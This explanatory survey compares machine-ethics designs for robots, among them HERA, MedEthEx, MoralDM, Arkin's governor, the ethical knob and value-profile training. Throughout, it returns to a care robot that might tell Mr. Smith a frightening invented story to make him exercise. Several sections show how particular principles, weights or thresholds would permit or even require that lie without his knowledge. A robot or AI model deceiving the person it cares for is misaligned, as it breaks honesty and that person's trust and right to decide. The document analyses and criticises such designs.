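The Kantian principle can forbid actions that harm nobody. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. Everyone is better off, and both utilitarianism and the doctrine of double effect permit the gift. The Kantian principle forbids it because Alice's happiness is a means to Celia's and not one of Bob's goals. If Bob also wants Alice to be happy, the principle permits the gift.

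The Kantian principle can also be more lenient than double effect. A man who has his leg amputated to save his life is harmed as a means to a good end, which double effect strictly speaking forbids. The Kantian principle allows the amputation because the goal benefits the man himself.

Mr. Smith's case has the same structure. The robot uses his false belief as a means, but its goal is his health, which benefits him and harms nobody. By Lindner and Bentzen's definitions, the robot treats him as an end, so the lie is permissible. One would expect Kant to forbid it. In their example of a false promise, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice without intending to repay her. The principle forbids this because his goal harms her, not because he is dishonest, so the example gives no reason to forbid the robot's lie.

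Another of Lindner and Bentzen's additions would even require the robot to lie. The basic principle lets Bob walk past while Alice drowns, because he isn't using her for anything. To deal with this, they add that one should choose a permissible action whose goals benefit the most people. In the robot's case, lying has a goal that benefits Mr. Smith, while refraining from the lie has no goal that benefits anyone.

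Lindner and Bentzen say that they were not trying to give the correct interpretation of Kant, and that their definitions can't explain why Kant thought it wrong to waste one's talents. But someone who installed this principle expecting an honest care robot would not get one.

### Judging whole plans

A care robot does many things in a day, and judging each action separately can mislead. If a utilitarian robot had to avoid every temporary loss, it could never make Mr. Smith do an unpleasant exercise that improved his health a month later. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel therefore apply the principles to whole plans:

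- The deontological principle permits a plan if none of its actions is bad in itself.
- The utilitarian principle permits a plan if no reachable final state is better than the one it leads to.
- The do-no-harm principle permits a plan if any harm in the final state would still be there whichever of the plan's actions the robot skipped.
- The Asimovian principle, after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, permits a plan only if no alternative plan would have avoided any of the harms in its final state.

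The Asimovian principle is so strict that it permits no plan in either the trolley or the footbridge case, because somebody dies whatever the bystander does, and each death, considered separately, is avoidable.

Evaluating only the final state has the odd result that a lie may not count if the robot later corrects it. Suppose the robot tells Mr. Smith the junkyard story on Monday and confesses a month later, when exercise has become a habit. At the end he is healthy and has no false belief. The utilitarian total includes no penalty for the month of deception, and the plan does not violate the do-no-harm principle. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel note that earlier harms count only if the person writing the model carries them forward to the final state. The deontological principle would rule out the lie, provided that the builder marked lying as bad in itself.

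Checking a plan can also take much more work than checking a single action. The definition of the do-no-harm principle refers to every way of leaving out some of the plan's actions. For a plan with 20 actions, there are about a million ways to do this, although a clever program may not have to try each one.

### Explaining a verdict

The formulas also let the robot explain its judgments. When an action fails a principle, the program records which condition failed, and IMMANUEL expresses this using a stored sentence pattern. Under the principle of double effect, for example, it can tell someone not to lie because "doing so would mean to utilize a bad means".

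Later work looks for the reasons behind a verdict more systematically. Suppose a plan contains two bad actions, telling Mr. Smith the junkyard story and secretly throwing away his cakes. Each is a sufficient reason for the deontological principle to forbid the plan, but neither is necessary, because removing one leaves the other. The robot has to drop both to make the plan permissible, so the complete explanation mentions both. If lying is the only bad action, its badness is both sufficient and necessary, as in an example from *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020).

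*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers users who ask why a robot did one thing and not another. The system constructs a plan containing the user's alternative, judges it, and presents it alongside the robot's original plan, with the reasons for each verdict.

They tested the explanations online with 300 people and analysed the responses of 245, after removing those who finished implausibly fast or slowly. Each participant read a robot's judgement of the trolley case with an explanation based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm. Three of the six versions also explained the alternative. Participants then predicted what the robot would conclude about the footbridge case.

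People's predictions depended strongly on which explanation they had read. People who had read the utilitarian one thought it more likely that the robot would approve of pushing the man than those who had read either of the others. Explaining the alternative as well made no significant difference. So people can pick up a simple principle from a single example, but the deontological group also relied on their own moral views. They had read only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, and had to work out for themselves that pushing a man off a bridge is. Krarup and colleagues caution that principles with several conditions, such as double effect, may need a fuller explanation.

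### Talking with IMMANUEL about lying

IMMANUEL, the robot that Lindner and colleagues built around HERA, is a 3D-printed humanoid head that can nod, shake its head, and move its eyes and jaw. In the 2017 study in which people debated lying with it, the robot always began by signalling that it was unsure whether the lie was right, then disagreed with whatever view the participant took, and finally asked for a justification. Lindner and colleagues found that people who leaned utilitarian were more certain of their view at the start than people who leaned deontological, but that this difference had disappeared by the end.

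Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, measured how much people blame a robot for what it does in a dilemma. Thirty students talked with IMMANUEL about dilemmas that its robot "colleagues" had supposedly faced, including one called Jonas who looked after Mr. Smith. The experimenter sat behind the participant and operated IMMANUEL with recorded sentences, so the study is evidence about people's reactions to a talking robot, not about HERA's reasoning. IMMANUEL asked what Jonas should do, revealed what he had done, and asked whether it was wrong. Participants then rated how much blame Jonas deserved on an 11-point scale up to 100.

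Sixteen of the thirty participants wanted Jonas to lie. The median blame was 35 if he lied and 10 if he didn't, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each participant heard only one of the two endings, so each median comes from about fifteen people.

| Dilemma | Option (median blame) | Option (median blame) |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to Mr. Smith | Lie (35) | Don't lie (10) |
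| Letting a child watch a forbidden film | Allow it (80) | Refuse (0) |
| Getting too much change in a shop | Donate it to an orphanage (70) | Give it back (0) |
| Runaway train in a coal mine | Save four miners (30) | Save one miner (50) |

Wächter and Lindner add up the medians and conclude that a utilitarian robot would receive 215 units of blame, compared with 60 for a deontological robot. They suggest that rules or a ranking of values may suit companion robots better than utilitarianism. The totals support this less strongly than they appear to, because 150 of the utilitarian robot's 215 units come from the film and the change, where Wächter and Lindner had to decide what a utilitarian would do. They grant that a utilitarian might be indifferent about the change, and one who worried about parents' trust might refuse the film. On the lie and the coal mine alone, the totals are 65 and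 60. The robot with ranked values does best, with 40 units in the more favourable calculation, but Wächter and Lindner derived its ranking from the same blame ratings they used to score it.

The participants' arguments are more useful for building a model of the lying case. Participants gave 22, including the usefulness of the lie (nine mentions), Mr. Smith's responsibility for his own health (seven), the idea that it was only a white lie (six), the betrayal of his trust (five), and looking for another way to motivate him (five). HERA's model represents the usefulness of the lie and treats the false belief as slightly bad. It has no variable for trust or for Mr. Smith's right to decide about his own health, and no third option, such as motivating him another way. Adding these would let both double effect and utilitarianism take more of the participants' arguments into account.

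A robot with conflicting verdicts could also admit that it is unsure, which was one of Lindner and colleagues' reasons for installing several principles. *Felix Lindner Publications*, on Lindner's website, summarizes a pilot study of this that he and Hanna Stellmach ran in 2018. They showed 80 people a video of a robot that explained a moral dilemma and its decision, sounding either certain or uncertain. People who didn't already know the dilemma blamed the uncertain robot more for the same action. So people might blame Mr. Smith's robot more if it voiced its doubts and then lied anyway than if it lied with confidence. But the robot in the video made its own decision, so the pilot didn't test how people would react to a robot that voiced its doubts and asked a nurse to decide.

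## What other designs combine theories or make them exchangeable?

HERA works out what each principle permits but does not resolve conflicts between them. Other designers have built in a way to settle such conflicts. Their systems differ mainly in what the designer fixes in advance and what someone can change later. Depending on the system, that person may be able to change the order of the duties, the theory, or only the facts about a case.

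### Learning which duty comes first

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson began with a single theory, act utilitarianism. For each person an action would affect, their program Jeremy multiplies the amount of pleasure or displeasure by its likelihood, then adds up the results. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) moved on from this theory because it could justify killing one person to save five. They preferred Ross's duties, partly because his list already draws on rival theories. Fidelity, reparation, gratitude and justice are Kantian in spirit, beneficence and non-maleficence come from utilitarianism, and self-improvement keeps the best part of egoism.

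MedEthEx, the advice program for health workers, uses ethicists' judgements to learn a rule for settling conflicts between duties. Ross told people to settle these conflicts by intuition, which lets anyone treat the most convenient duty as the most important. The program covers only dilemmas in which a patient has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both actions on the duties of autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence, from −2 for seriously violating a duty to +2 for fully satisfying it.

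Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medicine. Accepting his refusal scores +2 for autonomy and −2 for each of the other duties. The ethicist judges that accepting it is right, and the program searches for the least specific rule that fits this case and all the earlier ones. There are 18 possible cases (two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of lost benefit), and Anderson and colleagues needed only four to get a rule that covered the rest.

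*Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) restates the Andersons' position that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate non-maleficence or severely violate beneficence. By that standard, she would try again in 7 of the 18 cases. She would talk again with a patient who has an irrational fear of medicine, but not with the religious patient.

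The training judgements came from one book on medical decisions and from the team's own ethicist. Nallur adds that MedEthEx was a proof of concept that nobody tested in practice with human users.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general program that doesn't start with a list of duties. An ethicist enters cases, and the program infers the duties from the features that make one action better than another. If one case has the same features as another but the ethicist judges them differently, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale.

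The example for GenEth is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should not take over. In the second, he drifts in and out of his lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. GenEth uses these two cases to derive a rule that favours the action that better keeps the car in its lane or, if the actions are equal in that respect, the one that respects the driver's autonomy. By the fourth case, preventing a collision is also a sufficient reason to take over.

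That rule still has a serious gap. In the Andersons' sixth case, the driver is about to hit a person and hasn't begun to brake. The Andersons score the two actions as equal on lane-keeping and collisions, so the rule from the first four cases would leave the driver in control. Entering the sixth case fixes this, but someone had to think of that case first. The Andersons call the program's verdicts on untested cases provisional, which seems right. They also checked its principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", in which ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions.

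*Robot be good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes running the same approach on Nao, a small humanoid robot programmed to remind patients to take their medication. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much benefit the patient could lose, and how long each would take to happen. Nao updates its duty scores as time passes and reminds the patient once its principle favours doing so. It emails the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

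Anderson and Anderson write that Nao should challenge a patient whenever accepting his decision would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote his welfare. This wording includes no condition about whether the refusal is fully autonomous. Taken literally, it would have Nao challenge the religious patient whose refusal MedEthEx would accept. The wording may be a simplification for a magazine, but a robot built to follow it would challenge patients more often than one that followed MedEthEx.

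With Mr. Smith, MedEthEx would choose only between accepting his refusal to exercise and making another honest attempt to persuade him. That is an improvement on a robot that can only lie or keep quiet. To add the junkyard story as an option, the builders would need ethicists to agree about it. They probably wouldn't, and Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. Their method therefore can't settle a dispute between a utilitarian and a defender of double effect, because it can rank duties only when ethicists agree on the right answers.

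### Fixed rankings

A designer can instead rank the theories and use the second only when the first gives no answer. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe MoralDM, a 2008 system by Dehghani and colleagues with deontological and utilitarian modes. MoralDM first checks whether a case involves a sacred value, one that people refuse to trade for any benefit. If it doesn't, the system picks the option with the highest utility. A care robot of this kind would tell Mr. Smith the truth regardless of the effect on his health if its builder had listed honesty as sacred, and would lie to him otherwise.

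MoralDM decides by utility when no duty applies. Mermet and Simon's agents follow moral rules and have a second level of "ethical rules" that applies only when the moral rules conflict. Tolmeijer and colleagues class this system as purely deontological, since the second level also consists of rules. They report that Mermet and Simon formally checked whether the system chose the correct ethical rule in such conflicts.

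Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that the second theory may recommend something the first theory opposes. MoralDM, for example, puts duties first, but only the duties on its list. If honesty is missing from that list, the utilitarian mode permits a lie that any Kantian would reject.

Pontier and Hoorn's medical reasoner is the one ranked hybrid in the 2020 survey that puts consequences before duties. The program uses three duties to estimate total utility, because working out every consequence for everyone would take too long. The duties therefore apply from the start, although the label suggests that they wait until the consequences fail to settle a case. The weights are 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for non-maleficence and 0.52 for beneficence. For each action, the program multiplies each weight by a number between −1 and 1 for how well the action serves that duty, then adds up the results.

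For the patient who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds, this gives:

- trying again: −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.74 + 1 × 0.52 = 0.76
- accepting: 1 × 1 − 1 × 0.74 − 1 × 0.52 = −0.26

The sum therefore favours pressing the patient. Pontier and Hoorn wanted to match the judgements of medical ethicists, who say that the health worker should accept the patient's decision, so they added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy. With this rule, accepting scores 1.74 and becomes the preferred action.

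Changing the weights would not have solved the problem. Another patient refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer, and the ethicists say to try again. With Pontier and Hoorn's scores, trying again wins only if the weights for non-maleficence and beneficence add up to more than the weight for autonomy. In the religious case, accepting the patient's decision wins only if they add up to less than three quarters of the autonomy weight. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, which supports Anderson and colleagues' claim that simple weights can't express how the duties relate to each other.

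The extra rule can make the robot's choice depend on a smaller difference in autonomy than anyone can measure. Pontier and Hoorn count truthfulness as part of autonomy. Suppose a builder gives honesty with Mr. Smith a 1 for autonomy and −1 for the other two duties, and gives the lie the opposite scores. Honesty then scores 1.74 and the lie 0.26, so the robot tells the truth. If the builder lowers honesty's autonomy score to 0.9, perhaps because Mr. Smith has been a little depressed, honesty loses its bonus and drops to −0.36, and the robot lies.

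The reasoner agreed with the ethicists in all six test cases. This agreement is weak evidence because Pontier and Hoorn based the order of the weights on the Andersons' account of medical ethics and added the rule to fit one of the six cases. They also doubt that one ranking suits every setting. Staff on a postnatal ward loved a hospital robot called TUG, while staff on an oncology ward found the same robot rude and sometimes kicked it.

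A later version, described in *Moral Coppélia* by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, divides autonomy into freedom from interference and the ability to make a considered choice, and multiplies the two. The ability to choose is itself the product of adequate information, cognitive functioning and reflection. If the junkyard story left Mr. Smith with no adequate information about his choice, the information factor would be 0, and so would his autonomy. This seems to explain what is wrong with the lie better than a fixed penalty for a false belief does.

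Pontier and colleagues also let the machine weigh morality against its own goals and simulated emotions, with adjustable weights. In the earlier paper, Pontier and Hoorn suggested giving moral reasoning a bit less weight in companion robots, since people may find morally perfect characters boring. That setting is risky for a robot that looks after Mr. Smith. The later version's main empirical success was predicting how likely people said they were to commit crimes, in an experiment with 153 participants. This may make it a good psychological model, but it doesn't justify letting the model guide a care robot.

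### A separate ranking for each agent

Ethicaa, which Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier described in 2016, is for settings with several software agents. Each agent has its own order of principles, whereas in the designs discussed so far, one ranking governs every copy of the system. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that Ethicaa's judgement function accepts many kinds of input and isn't tied to one type of theory. The designer fixes the procedure for judging, but the principles and their order can vary.

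Suppose Mr. Smith's robot ranks double effect first and a scheduling agent at his clinic ranks utilitarianism first. The clinic's agent would recommend the junkyard story, and the robot would refuse to tell it. Each agent's ranking settles the conflict between its own principles, but it can't resolve the disagreement between the two agents.

Two agents may follow different ethical systems, or rank the same ones differently. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier thought these differences important enough to propose "personal values" as a further category of machine ethics, beside top-down, bottom-up and hybrid methods. Their 2018 system, as Tolmeijer and colleagues describe it, is a formal language in which a builder can state a dilemma once and resolve it under several frameworks, including a consequentialist and a deontological one. This makes the frameworks easy to compare.

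Exchanging theories doesn't always change the outcome. In 2007 Ganascia modelled Aristotle's ethics, Kant's ethics, and the political principles of Benjamin Constant. Kant and Constant disagreed about lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Constant argued, against Kant, that we owe the truth only to people with a right to it. Mr. Smith presumably has a right to the truth about his own robot, so a robot that followed Constant instead of Kant would probably still be honest with him.

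According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, when two norms conflict, the agent designed by Neto and colleagues selects the one that contributes most to its intentions and desires. This is a poor rule for a care robot, because if the robot's main goal is to get Mr. Smith exercising, it will select whichever norm supports the lie.

### Different jobs for different theories

Theories conflict less if they are used for different parts of a decision. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) built a system of separate modules. One models actions and their effects, and another traces which results an agent's actions caused. The ethical part distinguishes the good (the value of outcomes) from the right (what an agent may do). A builder who decided that Mr. Smith's trust mattered as well as his health could change only the account of the good.

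According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, this system, like HERA, has no ranking, so the builder has to add one for cases where the good and the right conflict. The evidence that the design works is a single medical scenario, which Berreby and colleagues offer as a proof of concept.

Thornton and colleagues (2017) use three ethical theories for different purposes in an automated vehicle. Duties and consequences determine the constraints on driving and the weight given to various outcomes. Virtue ethics adjusts the goals to the vehicle's role, so avoiding traffic violations has less weight for an ambulance than for a taxi. This kind of division can conceal a ranking. If a care robot treated "do not lie" as a constraint and maximized Mr. Smith's health within it, honesty would always take priority over his health, just as it would under an explicit ranking.

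Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, turn three principles (generalization, autonomy and utility) into tests for a plan of action. They don't rank the principles, and a plan that fails any test is unethical. They use machine learning only to supply the facts, because what people do can't by itself establish what they ought to do. As a warning, they cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users and was soon posting racist messages.

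In Mr. Smith's case, the plan would be "if a patient refuses to exercise, tell him a frightening lie". The generalization test might depend on whether patients would still believe such lies if every care robot told them. A learning system could estimate that from data, but it could not overrule the principle by observing that many carers tell white lies.

### Keeping ethics apart from the task

Some designers leave the robot's ordinary controller unchanged and add a component that checks its plans. The best-known example is Ronald Arkin's design for military robots, first described in 2007. Its "ethical governor" suppresses lethal action that would break the laws of war or the army's rules of engagement. According to Nallur, the architecture does not specify how to decide whether an act is permissible, so a builder could in principle change the ethical reasoning without redesigning the rest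 of the robot.

During operation, Arkin's "ethical adaptor" can change the robot's constraints only by making them stricter, according to Tolmeijer and colleagues. This is a sensible safeguard for a weapon, since a fault in the adaptor shouldn't give the robot new permission to kill. But the constraints work only as well as the robot can apply them. The laws of war require attacks to be proportionate, and Nallur thinks no known governor could judge whether an attack is.

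A governor that only blocks actions could stop the junkyard story, but the controller would still need an honest way to motivate Mr. Smith. The ethical layer in Vanderelst and Winfield's 2018 robot can also create new goals. The robot follows Asimov's three laws, in order of priority: don't harm humans or let them come to harm, obey orders, and protect yourself. Breaking the first law has the largest negative utility and breaking the third the smallest. Every few seconds, the layer simulates what would happen if the robot carried on with its current plan. If the simulation predicts a violation, the layer interrupts the controller and sets goals that reduce the damage.

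This delays the robot's task. Nallur explains that a robot delivering a package returns to the delivery only once it has met the new goals, and if the world changes in the meantime, the ethical layer may set more goals. In a busy care home, such a robot might struggle to finish anything. Keeping ethics in a separate layer makes it easier to replace, but also easier to break without changing the rest of the robot. Nallur also warns that the utilities make the robot's ethics "extremely fragile", since a small typing error could reverse its priorities.

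| Design | Theories or principles held | Who sets the ranking | What happens on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx and GenEth | One theory with several duties | Ethicists, through the cases they judge | The learned rule decides; people decide where ethicists disagree |
| MoralDM | Duties and utilitarianism | Designer | A sacred value takes priority; otherwise the highest utility wins |
| Pontier and Hoorn's reasoner | Three duties, used to estimate utility | Designer, through weights and an extra rule | The highest score wins, with a bonus for fully respecting autonomy |
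| Ethicaa | Several principles | Whoever sets up each agent | Each agent follows its own order, so agents may still disagree |
| Berreby and co-authors' modules | Accounts of the good and the right | No fixed ranking | The builder has to add a priority |
| Kim and colleagues' tests | Generalization, autonomy and utility | No ranking | One failed test rules a plan out |
| Arkin's governor | Laws of war and rules of engagement, with consequences second | Designer; the adaptor can only tighten constraints | The governor suppresses the lethal action |
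| Vanderelst and Winfield's layer | Asimov's three laws | Designer, through utilities | The layer interrupts the task and sets goals that reduce the damage |

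## How can a user choose a robot's ethical principles?

In most of the designs so far, a programmer or an ethicist ranks the principles before the robot enters a home. User selection lets someone closer to the robot make that decision. How much control this gives depends on who counts as the user, what that person chooses, and when.

### Who chooses, what and when

Mr. Smith's robot could have at least four users. A technician from the developer installs it, a care company sets the policy for all its clients, his daughter might own it, and Mr. Smith lives with it. *Background knowledge and State of the Art* describes how research on systems that combine people and software agents distinguishes principals from stakeholders. Both have interests in the system, but only principals make decisions in it. If the care company picks the settings, Mr. Smith is a stakeholder but not a principal, even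 in his own home.

The user might choose a whole theory, such as utilitarianism, from a menu. This takes one decision, but to choose well, the user has to predict what the theory implies in situations that haven't come up yet. Participants in a study by Krarup and colleagues managed something like this with trolley problems, but they weren't choosing a principle that would affect them afterwards.

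A user could instead rank several principles, as in Ethicaa. An Ethicaa agent discards the actions that are immoral under its top principle, then works down the list until one action is left (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, 2023, *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*). The lower principles affect the choice only when the first one permits several actions. For Mr. Smith's robot, whichever principle comes first leaves only one option, so ranking them amounts to choosing one theory.

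Other methods ask for less philosophy. The user sets a weight, or says what the robot should do in a particular case.

The user can choose principles when setting up the robot, once for each type of situation, or in the moment. Choosing in the moment takes the least foresight, but Mr. Smith can't choose then whether the robot should lie to him, because asking him would reveal the lie. He has to decide in advance, or someone else has to decide for him.

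### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed a control that lets the passenger of a self-driving car decide what the car should do if a crash is unavoidable. The simplest version has three positions. In the altruistic position, the car always sacrifices its passenger to save other people, and in the egoistic position, it always saves its passenger. In the impartial position, it minimizes the number of deaths and breaks ties with a default or a random choice. The passenger can change the setting between trips, for example when there is a child on board.

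Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob, because nobody knows for certain who will die in a real crash. The knob's position x, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight given to a pedestrian's life. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability p and driving straight would kill the pedestrian with probability q, the car swerves when x × p is less than (1 − x) × q and drives straight when it is greater.

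Here is one crash, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, at three positions of the knob:

| Weight of the passenger's life | Swerving | Driving straight on | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | swerves |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | drives straight on |

The result changes at about 0.58. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.9, the car would swerve even at 0.6, because 0.30 is less than 0.36. But with four passengers and two pedestrians, those figures become 1.2 and 0.72, and the car drives straight on.

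So a passenger can't tell from the knob who will be safe. The setting determines how much the passenger's life counts relative to a pedestrian's, and the scale makes this hard to judge. At 0.6, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much. At 0.95, it counts 19 times as much, and the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 6% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept such a setting, but they leave it to each legal system to decide the limit.

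The knob also offers less moral choice than its name suggests. If the passenger is in no danger and the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, it hits the passer-by at every setting. Some passengers think that killing is worse than letting die and would want the car to stay on course. Contissa and colleagues reply that this distinction can't justify a setting fixed before the accident. That reply seems unconvincing, since a person can decide in advance never to steer at anyone.

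The passenger also doesn't choose how the car weighs risks to different people. In the design by Contissa and colleagues, the manufacturer would make that choice. Suppose driving on gives one pedestrian a 0.9 chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 0.6 chance. A utilitarian car drives on, because it expects 0.9 deaths instead of 1.8. A car that minimizes the risk to the worst-off person, a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, swerves. Contissa and colleagues find the Rawlsian answer counterintuitive, and they may be right. Someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be has a 45% chance of dying if the car swerves and a 22.5% chance if it drives on.

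They did not test the knob on passengers. The closest evidence they cite is a set of three online surveys from 2015 by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which most respondents approved of cars that minimize deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. People's opinions about the setting evidently depend on whether they picture themselves inside the car. The surveys don't show that anyone could express such an opinion as a number like 0.6.

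Mr. Smith could be given a knob that trades honesty against health. He would set it when the robot arrived, and he would need to know what units it used. In Lindner and colleagues' model, the false belief lowers utility by 1, and ill health lowers it by 10 compared with good health. If honesty has weight h and health has weight 1 − h, the robot tells the truth only when h × 1 is greater than (1 − h) × 10, so h must be above about 0.91. The robot would lie to Mr. Smith if he set the knob to 0.8, although he would probably think he had asked for an honest robot.

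### Practice questions for the person who needs care

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn wants the robot to work out the weights from the user's answers to concrete questions. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (Misselhorn 2019) starts from three objections to Anderson and Anderson's care robot. The first is that the robot relies on ethicists, although it is unclear what makes someone an expert on how another person should live. The second is that its three duties are too coarse, since they don't separate physical health from mental well-being and leave out dignity and privacy. The third is that it applies the same learned rules to every patient.

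Her alternative has four steps:

1. Researchers interview people who are affected by elder care about the values that matter to them there. Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities, the things that people need to be able to do and be in order to live well, helps to sort the answers.
2. The researchers write everyday scenarios in which these values conflict.
3. Programmers turn the scenarios into a form that the robot can process.
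4. During a training phase, the robot presents the scenarios to its user, who picks an option in each. From the answers it builds a "moral value profile", a ranking of the user's values, and applies it to new situations.

One of Misselhorn's scenarios is about how soon and how insistently the robot should step in when the user isn't moving. Someone afraid of falling may welcome frequent checks, while someone who values independence may find them irritating. Another is about whether the robot should monitor the user's health all the time and report to a hospital, where health conflicts with privacy. After the training phase, the user can tell the robot whether its decisions were appropriate, and the robot keeps adjusting the profile accordingly.

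Misselhorn limits the proposal to people who are physically frail but mentally alert and who live at home. She would not use it in a care residence, or in a self-driving car, whose decisions affect many people besides the owner. Relatives and carers have no say in the profile as long as the user can make fundamental decisions.

The main attraction is that the user doesn't need to understand weights or theories. But the robot may misinterpret the user's answers. A woman who agrees to constant monitoring may care more about health than privacy, or she may trust her hospital with the data. The robot should act differently in these two cases when deciding whether to send a video to her son.

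People can also want too little for themselves. Misselhorn worries about old people who feel useless to society and think they don't deserve treatment. She suggests that ethicists discuss such attitudes with focus groups in the first step. But the user answers alone in the training phase, so someone who feels like a burden could still teach the robot to neglect him.

Misselhorn has designed the module but not built it, so there are no results on how well the profiles match what people want. One reviewer asked whether people would answer differently about themselves than about somebody else. Misselhorn calls this an empirical question. It is important in the lying case because Mr. Smith might approve of a white lie that gets another man out of his armchair but resent the same lie told to him.

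The robot could ask Mr. Smith about this during training, weeks before it had any reason to lie: "A man refuses to exercise. Should his robot remind him, frighten him with an invented story, or leave him alone?" If none of the training scenarios mentions lying, the robot has to guess. From his wish to be checked on after a fall, it might infer that he puts health above independence, and conclude that he would accept the junkyard story too. His later feedback would not correct the mistake, because he can't complain about a lie he hasn't discovered.

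### Asking when no option is good enough

Chaput and colleagues built a learning system that acts alone in easy cases and asks its user about dilemmas. It keeps a separate score for each moral value. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a longer account of the same approach, explains that averaging the scores would hide the need to choose, because an action that scores 0.5 on two values has the same average as one that scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

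The system works like this:

1. In a training phase, software agents try out many actions and learn how well each one serves each value.
2. The user sets a minimum for every value, as a percentage of the best score the action could have reached. The slides *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems* give the example of 50%, 75%, 50% and 60% for four values. The user may also enter alternatives, such as at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, or 80% on ecology and only 50% on well-being.
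3. If some action meets the minimums, the agent performs an acceptable action without asking. If no action does, the situation is a dilemma.
4. In a dilemma, the agent applies the Pareto principle to the scores to remove inferior actions, and then removes near-duplicates. The user picks one of the remaining actions.
5. The user also marks out a context, which is a range for each thing the agent can observe. When a later dilemma falls within those ranges, the agent repeats the chosen action.

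Chaput and colleagues tested the system in a simulated electricity grid, where each agent manages a building's energy. The four values were well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. At each step an agent had 45 possible actions. Removing the inferior ones left 16 on average, and then removing the near-duplicates left about four, ranging from two to seven.

Over 10,000 steps, the system prompted its user to define a context 42 times, mostly near the beginning. The number of future dilemmas that no context covered fell steeply within the first 50 steps. Answering 42 prompts is manageable, but the user was one of the authors and knew exactly what a context was. Chaput and colleagues say that the system needs studies with several non-expert users.

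Another problem with the measure is that it counts how many later dilemmas a context covers, not whether the user would have given the same answer in them. A careless user could stop the system from asking anything after the first question by setting a context wide enough to include everything. Setting a context carefully would mean considering 22 numbers, an upper and a lower limit for each of the 11 things the agents in the experiment observe.

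Users also can't pick an option that the agents never found. In a separate test with 20 random sets of preferences, every resulting policy scored around 0.2 out of 1 on environmental sustainability, so an environmentalist would see only poor options however high she set the minimum for that value.

For Mr. Smith, the minimums would matter more than the questions. Suppose the junkyard story scores 10% on honesty and 90% on health, while an honest reminder scores 100% and 40%. With both minimums at 50%, neither option is acceptable, so the robot asks what to do. If he lowers the health minimum to 40%, the robot gives him the honest reminder without asking. If he instead lowers the honesty minimum to 10%, it lies to him without asking. He would have to choose these minimums at set-up, and probably few people would recognize "honesty: 10%" as permission to deceive them.

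When the robot did ask, it would have to ask a nurse. She might approve the story for days when Mr. Smith has been sitting for more than six hours and his blood pressure is high. The robot would then repeat the story on every such day, even the day after his sister's funeral, unless the nurse had thought to make an exception for grief and the robot could observe that he was grieving.

### Rules with exceptions

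So far one person has made the choice. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, give it to a group. Their method produces SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. The group can include future users, carers, health workers, developers, lawyers, ethicists and community leaders. It meets while engineers are still designing the robot and goes through five stages:

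1. List the norms that matter where the robot will work. Townsend and colleagues begin with Ross's duties and add laws, professional codes, and religious and cultural sources.
2. Find a practical stand-in for each norm, connect it to something the robot can do, and write a simple rule. Asking for consent, for example, can stand in for respecting autonomy.
3. Look for ways in which the rule could damage another norm.
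4. Decide which norm matters more in that situation and add an exception that begins with "unless".
5. Label the rule, judge its effects, and return to stage 3 if the exception has caused a new problem.

Their example is a robot that helps people get dressed. The first rule, which respects the user's autonomy, is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This could expose someone who is half dressed, so the group adds an exception. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and says why. But a refusal might badly upset the user, so under a second exception the robot opens the curtains anyway if the user is highly distressed.

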